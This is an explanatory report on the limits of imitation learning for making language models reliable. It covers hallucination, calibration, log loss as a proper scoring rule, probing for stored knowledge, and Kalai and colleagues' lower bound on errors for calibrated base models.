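# Limits of imitation learning for producing reliable outputs in language models

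## What it means for a language model to imitate text and to be reliable

A language model is a computer program that computes how probable each possible continuation of a text is. Chatbots such as ChatGPT run on large language models. Developers first train such a model to imitate human writing, which teaches it grammar, style and many facts. Researchers disagree about whether imitation can also teach a model which of its outputs are likely to be right, so that it gives those answers and otherwise outputs "I don't know".

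In *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) asked DeepSeek-V3 for the birthday of the paper's first author, Adam Tauman Kalai, and told it to answer only if it knew the date. In three attempts, the model answered 3 July, 15 June and 1 January. All three were wrong, since his birthday is in autumn.

A model asked for someone's birthday can give the right date, invent one, or say "I don't know". If it learned nothing about the date in training, a guess will be right about once in 365 tries, as OpenAI's *Why language models hallucinate* (2025) points out, so "I don't know" is the only reply a user can safely act on. The dispute is about how to train a model to give that reply in such cases without also giving it to questions it could have answered. It may be enough to give the model more text to imitate, with "I don't know" written in at the right places. Or text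 written by others may never be enough, and the model may have to produce its own answers and have somebody judge them.

In this field, saying that a model "knows" an answer is shorthand for saying that it can produce the answer correctly. A model's knowledge boundary separates the questions it can answer correctly from those it cannot.

The invented birthdays are hallucinations, plausible but false statements that a model produces. Some researchers use the word more widely, for any output without a basis in the training data or the prompt. Surveys also distinguish intrinsic hallucinations, which contradict the user's prompt, from extrinsic ones, like the birthdays, which contradict the training data or the outside world. When Kalai and colleagues asked DeepSeek-V3 how many Ds are in "DEEPSEEK", it output 2 or 3 in ten trials. That error is intrinsic because the prompt contains the answer.

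Later models make such errors too. In November 2025 the same researchers asked three chatbots what "PGGB" stands for. *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2026) reports three different expansions, all false, including "Perfect Guard Group Buy". The error rate varies enormously between models. *Comparative assessment of large language models for microbial phenotype assignment* describes a test of 57 models on 200 made-up species names, in which the models were explicitly allowed to answer "NA" for an unknown species. The best model, gpt-5-nano, treated 0.5% of the names as real species, and the worst, llama-3.2-3b-instruct, treated 92% as real. Both are small models, so size alone does not explain the gap.

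### Predicting the next token

Models handle text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. A model may cut "DEEPSEEK" into D, EEP, SEE and K, for instance, which helps to explain the trouble with counting its letters. For every sequence of tokens the model computes a probability for each token that could come next, and the probability of a whole text is the product of these:

$$p_\theta(w_1 w_2 \dots w_n) = \prod_{t=1}^{n} p_\theta(w_t \mid w_1 \dots w_{t-1})$$

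Here $w_t$ is the token at position $t$, and $\theta$ stands for the model's parameters, the adjustable numbers inside it (DeepSeek-V3 has about 600 billion). Training changes $\theta$ so as to make a quantity called the loss as small as possible. For next-token prediction the loss is the negative sum of the log probabilities that the model gave to the tokens that really came next:

$$\mathcal{L}(\theta) = -\sum_{t=1}^{n} \log p_\theta(w_t \mid w_1 \dots w_{t-1})$$

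If the model gave the actual next token a probability of 1, that token adds nothing to the loss. At a probability of 0.5 it adds 0.69 (with natural logarithms), and at 0.01 it adds 4.6. So the loss is larger when the model gave a lower probability to what the writer actually wrote.

The formula has no term for truth. A sentence with the wrong birthday enters the sum in the same way as one with the right birthday, and, as OpenAI notes, the text carries no labels to tell them apart. A model may still come to assign higher probability to true sentences, but only indirectly, because people write true things more often than any particular false thing.

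Pretraining is the first training stage, in which a model learns to predict the next token in a large text corpus. The resulting base model writes fluently but is awkward to talk to. In the essay *Reinforcement Learning for Language Models*, Goldberg (2023) observes that such a model may respond to a question with an answer, more questions, or a remark about the context in which someone asked it. All of these follow questions in real text.

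### Copying written answers

To get from a base model to one that answers, developers usually turn to supervised fine-tuning, or SFT. They collect prompts, have people (or another model) write a good answer to each, and train on the pairs. *A Mechanistic Investigation of Supervised Fine Tuning* (2026) gives the loss for a set of $N$ prompts $x_i$ with answers $y_i$ as

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{SFT}}(\theta) = -\sum_{i=1}^{N} \log p_\theta(y_i \mid x_i)$$

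This objective has the same form as the pretraining loss. An answer is a string of tokens, so $\log p_\theta(y_i \mid x_i)$ is the sum of the log-probabilities of those tokens, each given the prompt and the part of the answer before it. The differences from pretraining are that the text has changed and the sum leaves out the prompt's tokens.

The same procedure has an older name outside language modeling. In imitation learning, a program learns a task from recordings of a demonstrator, the person or system whose behavior it copies. Behavior cloning is the simplest version: make the demonstrator's recorded actions as probable as possible. *LM-GRASP* (2026), which applies the method to putting jobs in order, minimizes an average over all $M$ recorded actions:

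$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{BC}}(\theta) = -\frac{1}{M} \sum_{j=1}^{M} \log \pi_\theta(a_j \mid s_j)$$

Here $s_j$ is the situation the demonstrator was in, $a_j$ is what the demonstrator did there, and $\pi_\theta(a_j \mid s_j)$ is the probability that the learner would do the same. If $s_j$ is the prompt plus the answer so far and $a_j$ is the next token, the behavior cloning loss equals the SFT loss, up to a constant factor for averaging. SFT on human answers is therefore behavior cloning, as *Anchored Supervised Fine-Tuning* (2025) also states. The demonstrator can also be another model. When developers train one model on the outputs of another, which is called distillation, the learner still copies something that came from outside it. *Large Language Model Post-Training* (2026) makes this point about synthetic data in general.

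Suppose the SFT data pairs the birthday question with the correct date. Training raises the probability of that date after that question, whether or not the model learned anything about the fact in pretraining. If the written answer is "I don't know", training raises the probability of that answer in the same way. Imitation can therefore teach a model to say "I don't know", but this does not ensure that the model will say it when it lacks the answer itself, because the loss only compares the model's output with the demonstrator's text.

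### Answering and being judged

Reinforcement learning, or RL, starts from the same prompts and supplies no answer to copy. The model produces its own, and a scorer returns a number. The scorer may be a person, a program that checks the answer against a key, or a reward model, which is a second model trained to predict the score that a judge would give. Where the score comes from a model of human preferences, the method goes by the name of reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). Jiang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Supervised Fine-Tuning versus Reinforcement Learning*, state the aim as

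$$\max_\theta \; \mathbb{E}_{x \sim \mathcal{D},\; y \sim p_\theta(\cdot \mid x)} \left[ r(x, y) \right]$$

where $r(x,y)$ is the score of answer $y$ to prompt $x$, and $\mathcal{D}$ is the set of prompts. The important symbol is the one under the expectation: $y$ comes from $p_\theta$, the model in its present state, where in SFT it came from a file. Training on outputs that the model has itself just produced is called on-policy.

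The two methods update the model's parameters in similar ways. An SFT step moves the parameters in the direction $\nabla_\theta \log p_\theta(y^* \mid x)$, which makes the demonstrator's answer $y^*$ more probable. The simplest form of RL step moves them along $r(x,y)\,\nabla_\theta \log p_\theta(y \mid x)$, where $y$ is the model's own answer and $r(x,y)$ is its score. A negative score reverses the step and makes the answer less probable.

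If the model outputs 15 June for Kalai's birthday and the scorer returns −1, the update makes the model less likely to give that date when asked again. The model does not learn the right date, because neither the score nor the update contains it. It may learn something about guessing birthdays, but what it learns depends on how the scorer ranks a right date, a wrong date and "I don't know".

RL also takes more work than SFT. Goldberg stresses that in RL the model gets a single score for a whole answer, with no indication of which parts were good or bad, while SFT supplies a target at every token. Good scorers are also hard to find, and human ones are slow and expensive. Goldberg uses "RL" more broadly than most, for any method that relies on an external scoring function. Jiang and colleagues reserve the term for methods in which the model learns from answers it generates during training.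 This report uses the narrower sense, and the difference matters when someone credits RL with a gain that any use of scores might have produced.

### Being right, and signaling when

People call a language model reliable if it is often right or if users can tell from its output which answers are right. These two senses are easily confused. More knowledge makes a model right more often, but it may not help users tell which answers are right.

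Consider three models with invented figures. Each answers the same 100 questions, gets 60 right and attaches a confidence to every answer.

| Model | Stated confidence | Number of answers | Number right | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 90% | 50 | 45 | 90% |
| A | 30% | 50 | 15 | 30% |
| B | 90% | 100 | 60 | 60% |
| C | 60% | 100 | 60 | 60% |

A and B are equally accurate overall, but only A's stated confidence helps identify its errors. A user who acts only on answers with a stated confidence above 50% will act on 50 of A's answers, 5 of them wrong, and on all 100 of B's, 40 of them wrong.

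A model is calibrated when its confidence matches its accuracy, so that 70% of the answers it gives with 70% confidence are right. The confidence can be a percentage that the model states, or one that a researcher computes from the probabilities the model gives to its own words. The standard comparison is with a weather forecaster. As Kalai and colleagues retell it, a minimal test is whether the average forecast matches the share of rainy days. In 1982, the statistician A. P. Dawid proposed a much stricter test, under which it must rain on about 30% of the days with a 30% forecast, about 80% of the days with an 80% forecast, and so on for every value.

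Model A passes Dawid's test and model B fails it. Model C also passes, which shows a gap in the definition, because C does not help its user find the 40 wrong answers. Relabeling every "90%" as "60%" is enough to turn B into C. *Can Language Models Learn When to Abstain?* (2026) accordingly treats finding an informative confidence score and calibrating that score as separate operations. The Brier score, a common measure, is sensitive to both informativeness and calibration. It averages the squared gap between the stated probability and the outcome, counting a right answer as 1 and a wrong one as 0, so lower is better. With the figures above, A gets 0.15, C gets 0.24 and B gets 0.33.

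A model can also be calibrated without being free of hallucination, and vice versa. Kalai and colleagues point out that a model that gets every answer wrong with 0% confidence is perfectly calibrated. A model that gets every answer right with 0% confidence never hallucinates, but its calibration is as bad as possible.

A model can also abstain, which means declining to answer, for example by outputting "I don't know". It might abstain because a question rests on a false premise or leaves out something essential, but the most important reason for the present dispute is that the question has a good answer that the model cannot reliably produce. The model answers when its confidence is above some threshold and declines when it is below. Describing the result takes two numbers. Coverage is the share of questions that the model answers, and selective risk is the share of those answers that are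 wrong. Either is easy to perfect by itself; for example, a program that outputs "I don't know" to every prompt never states a falsehood.

SimpleQA, a set of 4,326 short factual questions from OpenAI, lends itself to this kind of accounting because its graders mark each reply as correct, incorrect or not attempted. OpenAI's *Introducing SimpleQA* describes the ideal as many correct answers with few incorrect ones. Kalai and colleagues ran two OpenAI models on it:

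| Model | Right | Wrong | Not attempted | Right, among questions attempted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5-mini | 16.0% | 20.8% | 63.2% | 43% |
| o4-mini | 20.6% | 76.8% | 2.6% | 21% |

The last column is calculated by dividing figures from the others. o4-mini is the better model by the share of all questions answered correctly. But when the researchers told both models that wrong answers would not be penalized, GPT-5-mini attempted nearly every question and got 21.8% right, against 20.2% for o4-mini. The two therefore seem to know about equally much and to differ mainly in how they respond when they reach the limits of their knowledge. GPT-5-mini's restraint is far from perfect, since more than half of its answers in the table were wrong. The exact figures also vary between runs. OpenAI had earlier published abstention rates of 52% for gpt-5-thinking-mini and 1% for o4-mini. Both models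 were trained with RL as well as imitation, so we cannot tell from this comparison which kind of training teaches restraint.

### The two positions

Leo Gao, John Schulman and Yoav Goldberg argue that copying human answers teaches a model to claim more than it knows. People write the answers from their own knowledge and cannot see what the model knows, so some training examples will require knowledge the model lacks. On this view, the model needs feedback on answers it has produced itself, and Goldberg considers reinforcement learning necessary for questions that rely on the model's stored knowledge.

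Critics answer that well-chosen supervised training can be enough. A developer can test which questions a model answers correctly, then write training examples that answer those questions and say "I don't know" to the rest. Critics also doubt that RL works as well as its reputation suggests. A commenter on Goldberg's essay cited OpenAI's results for InstructGPT, an early instruction-following model, in which versions trained with SFT alone hallucinated less than those then trained with RLHF. Another commenter objected that this was true only of the largest version, and only by a small margin.

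## Why a model that predicts text well is calibrated and still states falsehoods

The pretraining loss has no term for truth. A model lowers its loss by matching its probabilities to how often each continuation occurs in text, so a model that predicts well tends to be calibrated. When the training data doesn't establish a person's birthday, the same objective leads the model to spread probability over many plausible dates, and generating text from it can produce a false one.

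### Log loss as a proper scoring rule

A scoring rule assigns a number to a stated probability and an outcome. The rule is proper if a forecaster gets the best expected score by stating the probability they believe. The pretraining loss is the negative logarithm of the probability the model gave to the token that came next. This loss, usually called log loss or cross-entropy, is a proper scoring rule.

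Suppose that 70% of the texts with a certain beginning continue with "yes" and 30% with "no". A model that gives "yes" the probability $\hat p$ has an expected loss of

$$L(\hat p) = -0.7 \ln \hat p - 0.3 \ln (1 - \hat p)$$

The derivative, $-0.7/\hat p + 0.3/(1-\hat p)$, is zero only at $\hat p = 0.7$, and the loss rises on either side. Not every plausible rule works like this. A linear rule, which charges one minus the probability given to what happened, looks just as sensible but rewards exaggeration:

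| Probability given to "yes" | Expected log loss | Expected linear loss |
|---|---|---|
| 0.50 | 0.69 | 0.50 |
| 0.70 | 0.61 | 0.42 |
| 0.90 | 0.76 | 0.34 |
| 0.99 | 1.39 | 0.30 |

The forecaster scores best under the linear rule by claiming certainty, but under log loss, overstating an accurate 70% as 99% more than doubles the expected loss.

The same holds for any number of possible tokens. If $p(w)$ is how often token $w$ really follows and $\hat p(w)$ is the model's probability for it, the expected loss splits into two parts:

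$$-\sum_w p(w) \ln \hat p(w) = -\sum_w p(w) \ln p(w) + \sum_w p(w) \ln \frac{p(w)}{\hat p(w)}$$

The first part depends only on the text, so training cannot change it. The second, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, is never negative and is zero only when $\hat p = p$.

No real model matches the text in every context, but calibration is a weaker requirement, and there is an argument that training should produce it. In *Trained on Tokens, Calibrated on Concepts*, Nakkiran, Bradley and colleagues (2025) consider a model that puts 70% on its favored answer across a set of questions but is right on only 60% of them. The model could reduce its loss by shifting some probability away from the favored answer whenever its confidence is 70%. With two possible answers per question, going from 70% to 60% cuts the average loss from 0.696 to 0.673. The model needs no new facts to make this correction. Nakkiran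 and colleagues prove that a model is calibrated exactly when no correction of this kind would lower its loss. They assume that pretraining finds all the easy corrections, and they support this assumption with proofs of weaker claims and with experiments.

### A calibrated guess is still a guess

If a model has learned nothing about when a certain person was born, it minimizes its expected log loss by giving each date a probability of 1/365, ignoring leap years and the slight unevenness of real birthdays. That expected loss is $\ln 365 \approx 5.90$. If the model put half its probability on 15 June and spread the rest evenly, its expected loss would rise to 6.57. Training on log loss therefore pushes the model towards the right level of uncertainty.

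To produce text, however, a program has to pick tokens. If it samples from these probabilities, it outputs a single date, which is almost surely wrong. Always picking the most probable token also yields a single date, so it does not help. The user sees "15 June" and cannot tell that the model gave 14 June the same probability.

The model can also continue with "I don't know", but it gives such words only the probability they have in that context in the training text. People who write "She was born on" nearly always follow it with a date. Kalai and Vempala (2024) remark in *Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate* that a completion that takes the sentence back and admits ignorance is improbable if the training data has no such retractions.

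Kalai and Vempala trace the problem to using the same probabilities both to predict text and to generate it. Their example is a sentence about a woman who had a tuna sandwich at a certain restaurant last Tuesday because the reviews called it divine. A phone keyboard that suggests "sandwich" after "tuna" works well, but a program that generates whole sentences of this sort, with invented people and meals, will produce almost nothing but falsehoods. Good prediction requires assigning probability to many plausible continuations, even though at most a few of them are true.

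Such inventions can be quite detailed. When Kalai and colleagues asked three chatbots for the title of Adam Kalai's dissertation, each gave a different title, university and year (2002, 2005 and 2007). None gave the correct title or the correct year, 2001.

### Falsehoods copied from human text

A model can also output a falsehood because people wrote it. Lin and colleagues (2022) built the benchmark TruthfulQA to measure factual errors in model output, and they called falsehoods that come from the training data "imitative falsehoods". Suppose that 80% of the texts about whether bats can see state that bats are blind. A model then minimizes its loss by giving the false claim a probability of 80%. Unlike invented birthdays, this error will not go away with more text of the same kind or a better fit to it.

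The two kinds of error also look different when the model is sampled repeatedly. If a model doesn't know someone's birthday and is asked for it fifty times, it will give about 47 different dates. The model trained on bat folklore would say that bats are blind in about forty of fifty answers. Repeated sampling can therefore expose a guess, but it makes a common misconception look like solid knowledge, because a model calibrated to human text repeats a claim about as often as the text does, whether or not the claim is true.

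TruthfulQA predates the current generation of models, and Kalai and colleagues cite evidence that training after pretraining reduces this type of error, including common misconceptions and conspiracy theories. Their mathematical result, described below, assumes a corpus with no false statements, so it concerns only the errors that would remain if all the training text were true.

### Calibration over meanings

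The probabilities discussed so far are for tokens, but a user cares about the answer, which can be worded in many ways. Asked for the capital of France, a model may output "Paris", "It's Paris" or a full sentence, so its probability for any one wording is not its confidence that the capital is Paris. A model can even be calibrated over tokens and still be useless. Kalai and Vempala give the example of trigram models, an old type that predicts each word from the two before it. These models are calibrated over words but mostly generate gibberish.

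Nakkiran and colleagues measured calibration over the meanings of answers instead. They sampled 50 answers from a model to each question, grouped those with the same meaning, and treated the share of answers in the largest group as the model's confidence. If a model had not learned a person's birthday, its answers would mostly differ, and the most common date would usually appear just twice, for a confidence of 4%. The researchers then checked whether confidence matched accuracy over a whole set of questions. For example, when the largest group held 70% of the answers, it should be right 70% of the time.

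They ran over 650 such tests on models with 0.5 to 72 billion parameters, using trivia, SimpleQA and two sets of mathematics problems. Base models that answered directly, in a word or a sentence, were well calibrated in nearly every test. Size made no significant difference. Even models with under a billion parameters, which contain far less knowledge, had confidence that matched their accuracy. Supervised fine-tuning, which still uses log loss, did little damage to calibration in the one family of models where they compared training stages, but many models with further training were overconfident.

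Nakkiran and colleagues' explanation requires that the model can predict how its answers will be distributed before it writes the first token, because it has to adjust that token according to the answers likely to follow. This is easy for the capital of France. When the model works out a mathematics problem step by step, it cannot predict its final answer in advance, so the explanation implies that calibration should fail. It did fail on grade-school problems, where base models that wrote out their reasoning were underconfident. Their most common final answer was almost always right, but it made up a much smaller share of the 50 answers than its accuracy warranted. Nakkiran and colleagues also trained small add-ons to Qwen2.5 base models to predict the distribution of final answers directly from the question. The models for which this was easy were also better calibrated.

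A base model's probabilities often contain a good estimate of how likely its answer is to be right, even though nobody trained the model specifically to have one. But this estimate shows up in how often each answer appears across, say, 50 samples, so someone who asks once and gets one answer doesn't see it.

### Whether the model can recognize a right answer

Another way to measure a model's confidence, which takes less compute, is to show it an answer and ask whether the answer is true. *Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know* (Kadavath et al., 2022) introduced a score of this kind, P(True), the probability that the model gives to the token "True" in reply. The paper concluded that the models it tested could mostly judge whether their own answers were correct, though those models are now several generations old.

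More recent work supports the method but shows that it misses part of the available signal. In *Inside-Out*, Gekhman, Ben David and colleagues (2025) compared what a model is likely to output with what can be read from its internal computations. They pair every right answer to a question with every plausible wrong one, and define the model's knowledge of that question as the share of pairs in which a score ranks the right answer higher. The score can be the probability that the model generates the answer, P(True), or the output of a probe. The probe is a simple classifier that the researchers trained to tell right answers from wrong ones, using the numbers inside the model as it processes the question and the answer.

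One of their questions was which company makes the Volvo B58. The B58 is a Volvo bus, but BMW makes an engine with the same name. These are the scores from Gemma 2 9B, an open model from Google:

| Candidate | Right? | Probability of being generated | P(True) | Probe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BMW | No | 0.761 | 0.941 | 0.024 |
| Volvo | Yes | 0.012 | 0.926 | 0.080 |
| BMW Group | No | 0.001 | 0.980 | 0.065 |
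| Volvo Buses | Yes | ≈ 0 | 0.980 | 0.465 |
| BMW engines | No | ≈ 0 | 0.245 | 0.028 |
| Stellantis | No | ≈ 0 | ≈ 0 | 0.002 |

Of the eight pairs of a right and a wrong answer, the generation probability ranks three correctly, P(True) ranks five, and the probe ranks all eight. P(True) rates two wrong answers at 94% or more, so it would be a poor guide to whether the model should answer.

The full study covered about 1,700 questions on spouses, manufacturers, record labels and authors, with 1,000 sampled answers to each. In every setting, P(True) was the best of the scores that use only the model's output probabilities, and the probe beat P(True), by an average relative margin of 40%. The margin was 57% for Gemma and 14% for Llama, so models differ a good deal in how much of their knowledge they fail to express. In 9% of the questions, the probe ranked the right answer above every wrong one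 even though the model had not produced it in any of its 1,000 samples.

Using the probe to choose answers would not make the model reliable. Picking the highest-scoring of 1,000 answers raised accuracy from 21.2% to only 23.7%. When the researchers added the right answer to the list wherever it was missing, accuracy rose to 32.0%. Reading the signal also required training the probe on labeled right and wrong answers to about 2,000 other questions, feedback that next-token prediction does not supply. All three models had between 7 and 9 billion parameters, and the gap might be different in larger ones.

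### Stored facts that do not come out

In *Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?*, Calderon, Ben-David and colleagues (2026) tested larger models, 13 in all, including GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Pro. They compared each model's answers in different contexts and did not look inside the models, because companies do not publish the parameters of GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Pro.

The study used 2,150 facts from Wikipedia. It defines a model as encoding a fact if the model can usually supply it when given the original passage up to the point where the fact appears, or a question placed at that point. A model knows a fact if it usually answers each of four questions about it correctly without the passage. Two of the four questions reverse the direction of the source. For example, if Wikipedia states that Oasis played its first gig at the Boardwalk club, the reverse question asks which band played its first gig there.

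The best models encoded 95–98% of the facts. They failed to recall 26–34% when they had to answer at once, and 11–12% even when they could first generate intermediate text, which Calderon and colleagues call thinking. The test for knowing a fact is strict, because one weak answer out of four counts as failure. Even so, most of these models' errors involved facts they had encoded.

The difference between encoding a fact and recalling it was clearest for rare facts. Gemini 3 Pro encoded 99.5% of the facts from the most visited fifth of pages and 94.5% of those from the least visited fifth. Of the facts it encoded, it could directly recall 84.6% of the popular ones and 63.3% of the rare ones. Nearly all the models found reverse questions harder than direct ones, but not in multiple-choice form, where they only had to recognize the right answer.

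Thinking recovered 40–65% of the facts that a model encoded but could not directly recall, and far fewer of those it did not encode. But thinking takes extra computation, and using it only where needed requires detecting when a direct answer is likely to fail, which abstaining also requires.

Some of these failures may occur because the model gets a single token wrong. *On the Tip of the Tongue* (2026) reports that, in an experiment on 16 open models in seven languages, supplying only the first token of the right answer eliminated a large share of the errors. The first token rules out most wrong answers, so it might help even a model that hasn't stored the fact. But the models also often recognized the completed answer as correct, which a lucky guess would explain less well.

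Questions do not divide cleanly into those a model can answer and those it cannot. A model may fail on a question, succeed on a rephrased or reversed version, and recognize the answer when shown it. Anyone who writes training examples with the answer "I don't know" has to decide whether to count such facts as known. When the model can recognize a fact but not produce it, abstaining is safe but wastes some of the model's knowledge.

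### Turning a language model into a classifier

Other facts are missing from the training data altogether. Kalai, Nachum, Vempala and Zhang (preprint, September 2025; Nature, 2026) derived a lower limit on how often a calibrated base model must make errors, and their argument is strongest for these missing facts. They reason that producing valid text is at least as hard as telling valid text from errors, so any difficulty in the second task carries over to the first.

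The simplest version has no prompts. Let $\mathcal{X}$ be a finite set of plausible texts, such as statements about birthdays. Each text is either valid, and belongs to the set $\mathcal{V}$, or an error, and belongs to $\mathcal{E}$. "I don't know" counts as valid. The training text follows a probability distribution $p$ that contains no errors, so $p(\mathcal{E}) = 0$. The trained model is another distribution, $\hat p$, and its error rate is the total probability that it gives to errors:

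$$\text{err} = \hat p(\mathcal{E}) = \sum_{x \in \mathcal{E}} \hat p(x)$$

Kalai and colleagues define a classification task called Is-It-Valid, in which a classifier must label a text as valid or as an error. The text comes from the training distribution half of the time and from the set of errors the other half, with every error equally likely.

Any language model can act as this classifier because it assigns a probability to every text. The classifier labels $x$ as valid if $\hat p(x) > 1/|\mathcal{E}|$ and as an error otherwise, where $|\mathcal{E}|$ is the number of possible errors. This threshold is the probability of picking any given error uniformly at random from all possible errors. The share of texts that the classifier mislabels is $\text{err}_{\text{iiv}}$.

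The theorem states that for every model,

$$\text{err} \;\ge\; 2 \cdot \text{err}_{\text{iiv}} - \frac{|\mathcal{V}|}{|\mathcal{E}|} - \delta$$

- $\text{err}$ is the probability that a text generated by the model is an error.
- $\text{err}_{\text{iiv}}$ is the model's misclassification rate on the Is-It-Valid task.
- $|\mathcal{V}|/|\mathcal{E}|$ is the number of valid texts divided by the number of errors. For birthdays it is small, since each person has one right date and 364 wrong ones.
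- $\delta = |\hat p(T) - p(T)|$ measures one kind of miscalibration. $T$ is the set of texts that the model labels as valid, $\hat p(T)$ is how often the model generates a text from this set, and $p(T)$ is how often the training distribution does.

In an invented example, the training distribution consists of birthday statements about 1,000 people, all equally common. The model has learned 800 of the birthdays and nothing about the other 200. It gives each of the 800 learned statements a probability of 1/1,000. For the other 200 people, it spreads its probability evenly over the 365 dates, giving each statement 1/365,000.

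There are 1,000 valid statements and 364,000 errors, so the threshold is 1/364,000. Every statement about the 200 unknown people has a probability just below the threshold, so the model labels them all as errors, including the 200 true birthdays. Those true birthdays make up a fifth of the valid half of the task, so $\text{err}_{\text{iiv}}$ is 0.1. The ratio $|\mathcal{V}|/|\mathcal{E}|$ is 1/364, or about 0.003. The set $T$ holds the 800 known birthdays, which have a total probability of 80% in both the model and the text, so $\delta$ is zero. The theorem then gives a minimum error rate of 0.2 − 0.003 = 0.197. The actual rate is 0.2 × 364/365, or about 0.199.

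### Why the bound holds

The proof treats texts above and below the threshold separately. Above it, the classifier's only mistakes are erroneous texts that it labels as valid. Each of these texts has probability $1/(2|\mathcal{E}|)$ in the classification task, but the model generates it with probability greater than $1/|\mathcal{E}|$. So these texts add at least twice as much to the generation error rate as to the misclassification rate.

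Below the threshold, the classifier's mistakes are valid texts that it labels as errors. The training distribution contains only valid text, so twice the share of these mistakes in the task equals $p(B)$, the probability that distribution gives to the set $B$ of texts below the threshold. The model gives $B$ nearly the same probability, at least $p(B) - \delta$. At most $|\mathcal{V}|$ texts in $B$ are valid, and the model gives each no more than $1/|\mathcal{E}|$, so it must give errors in $B$ at least $p(B) - \delta - |\mathcal{V}|/|\mathcal{E}|$. Adding the bounds for texts above and below the threshold gives the theorem.

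A calibrated model has to assign the right total probability to low-probability texts. If it cannot distinguish the true ones from the false ones, most of that probability will fall on false ones.

Minimizing log loss during pretraining should make $\delta$ small. Suppose we multiply the probabilities of all texts in $T$ by a factor $s$ and rescale so that all probabilities sum to 1. Kalai and colleagues show that $\delta$ equals the size of the slope of the loss with respect to $s$ at $s = 1$. If $\delta$ is not zero, a slight change to $s$ in one direction will reduce the loss. Training should find such a simple improvement, just as it should correct a model that is 70% confident but right only 60% of the time.

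This is a weak form of calibration because it concerns a single threshold. A model that gives every text the same probability has a $\delta$ of zero, even though its probabilities carry no information. The bound requires only this condition, not calibration at every level of confidence, which makes the argument stronger.

### Facts that appear once

The example above specified how many birthdays the model had failed to learn, but nobody knows that number for a real corpus. In their earlier paper, Kalai and Vempala found a substitute using a method that goes back to Alan Turing. The method estimates the probability that the next item in a series will be new from the share of items so far that have appeared exactly once. If 20% of the birthday statements in a corpus concern people whose birthday appears there only once, then about 20% of further statements from the same source would concern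 people whose birthday isn't in the corpus.

The figure in the 2025 preprint follows from this. If 20% of birthday facts appear exactly once in the corpus, we should expect a base model to hallucinate on at least 20% of birthday facts. The once-seen facts matter because their number indicates how many other facts are missing from the corpus. A model may have memorized all of the once-seen facts and still hallucinate on the missing ones.

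The full version covers prompts and allows for abstention. For each question, one answer is correct, chosen at random and independently of all other answers, so that nothing in the training data helps to infer it. With $N$ training examples and a share $\text{sr}$ of them that appear once (not counting abstentions), any training method produces, with a probability of at least 99%, a model for which

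$$\text{err} \;\ge\; \text{sr} - \delta - \frac{2}{m} - \frac{6 \ln N + 35}{\sqrt{N}}$$

Here $m$ is the smallest number of wrong answers that any question has, which is 364 for birthdays. With a billion examples and $\text{sr} = 0.2$, the two fractions are about 0.005 each, so a calibrated model must have an error rate of at least about 0.19. With 10,000 examples, the last fraction is 0.9, which makes the bound negative, so it rules out no error rate. For large $N$ the bound is close to the best possible, because Kalai and colleagues give an algorithm that produces a calibrated model with an error rate of about $\text{sr}$.

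The theorem's prediction depends on the type of fact. The capitals of countries appear many times in any large corpus, so $\text{sr}$ is near zero and the theorem gives no meaningful lower bound on hallucination, which is consistent with how rarely models get them wrong. Posts about what someone had for lunch are at the other extreme. Kalai and Vempala imagine that half of these posts contain a fact found nowhere else, in which case a calibrated model would hallucinate in about half of the lunch posts it generates.

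This statistical explanation fits references to books and articles less well. Authors advertise their publications, so most titles appear several times in the training data, and a model has no statistical need to invent any. Yet made-up references have been among the most notorious hallucinations. A court once fined lawyers $5,000 for citing cases that did not exist. Kalai and Vempala suggest that the model's limited capacity may be the cause.

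Kalai and colleagues' general theorem also covers such failures, which they attribute to poor models. Their example is a trigram model that has to complete "She lost it and was completely out of" and "He lost it and was completely out of" with "her mind" or "his mind". The model uses only the last two words, which are the same in both sentences, so it must be wrong at least half the time. Fixing this requires a better model rather than more data. DeepSeek-V3's letter-counting errors seem to be of this type, since its sibling DeepSeek-R1 gets the count right by spelling the word out first.

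### What the bound does not show

The theorem does not make hallucination inevitable. A program that answers "I don't know" to every question makes no errors, and neither does one that answers from a fixed database and abstains on all other questions. Both satisfy the inequality because they are badly calibrated, as measured by $\delta$. If 5% of the training text consists of abstentions and the model outputs nothing else, $\delta$ is 0.95, and the right-hand side of the bound falls below zero. Kalai and colleagues conclude that hallucinations are inevitable only for base models, and Kalai and Vempala had already warned against reading their result as a proof that nothing can be done. Kalai and colleagues attribute the persistence of errors after later training to benchmarks that reward guessing.

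However, a model that never errs on unlearnable facts cannot also match the distribution of its training text. It could still attach accurate confidence to the answers it gives, because the theorem's $\delta$ compares generated text with human text and does not measure whether answers given with 70% confidence are right 70% of the time. A model that abstains on all 200 unknown people in the example and answers correctly for the other 800 is miscalibrated as measured by $\delta$, but its confidence in its answers could be perfectly calibrated.

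The strongest assumption is that unseen facts are arbitrary. Das and Srivastava (2026), in *Innovation*, explain that in the 2024 framework this means every statement outside the corpus is equally likely to be true, given the corpus. They note that the framework defines truth only as membership in the source, so for a model trained on Wikipedia, any statement found there is a fact. By that standard, a popular misconception in the source would count as a fact too. The assumption also doesn't cover facts that a model can work out for itself, such as a sum that never appeared in training. Kalai and Vempala restrict their claim to arbitrary facts for this reason.

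Das and Srivastava strengthen the result in one respect by arguing that giving up calibration is not enough for a model to avoid errors. The risk depends on how much probability the model gives to statements outside its training data, which they call innovation. They assume that true statements are rare among all possible ones and that the model cannot tell which unseen statements are true. Under these assumptions, a model that innovates will hallucinate with high probability, whether or not it is calibrated. A larger corpus alone cannot remove these errors if the model keeps producing new statements, and only a model that repeats what it has read is safe.

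According to Das and Srivastava's summary, Kleinberg and Mullainathan (2024) proved that an algorithm that sees only valid examples from an unknown language, with no feedback on errors, can eventually generate new strings that are all valid. This seems to contradict the claim that imitation must lead to errors, but Kalai and colleagues reply that this line of work shows a trade-off. For broad classes of languages, a model that goes beyond its training data will either produce some invalid output or fail to cover the full range of valid output. A model trained by imitation therefore need not state falsehoods if it may leave things out, which again makes abstention the central issue.

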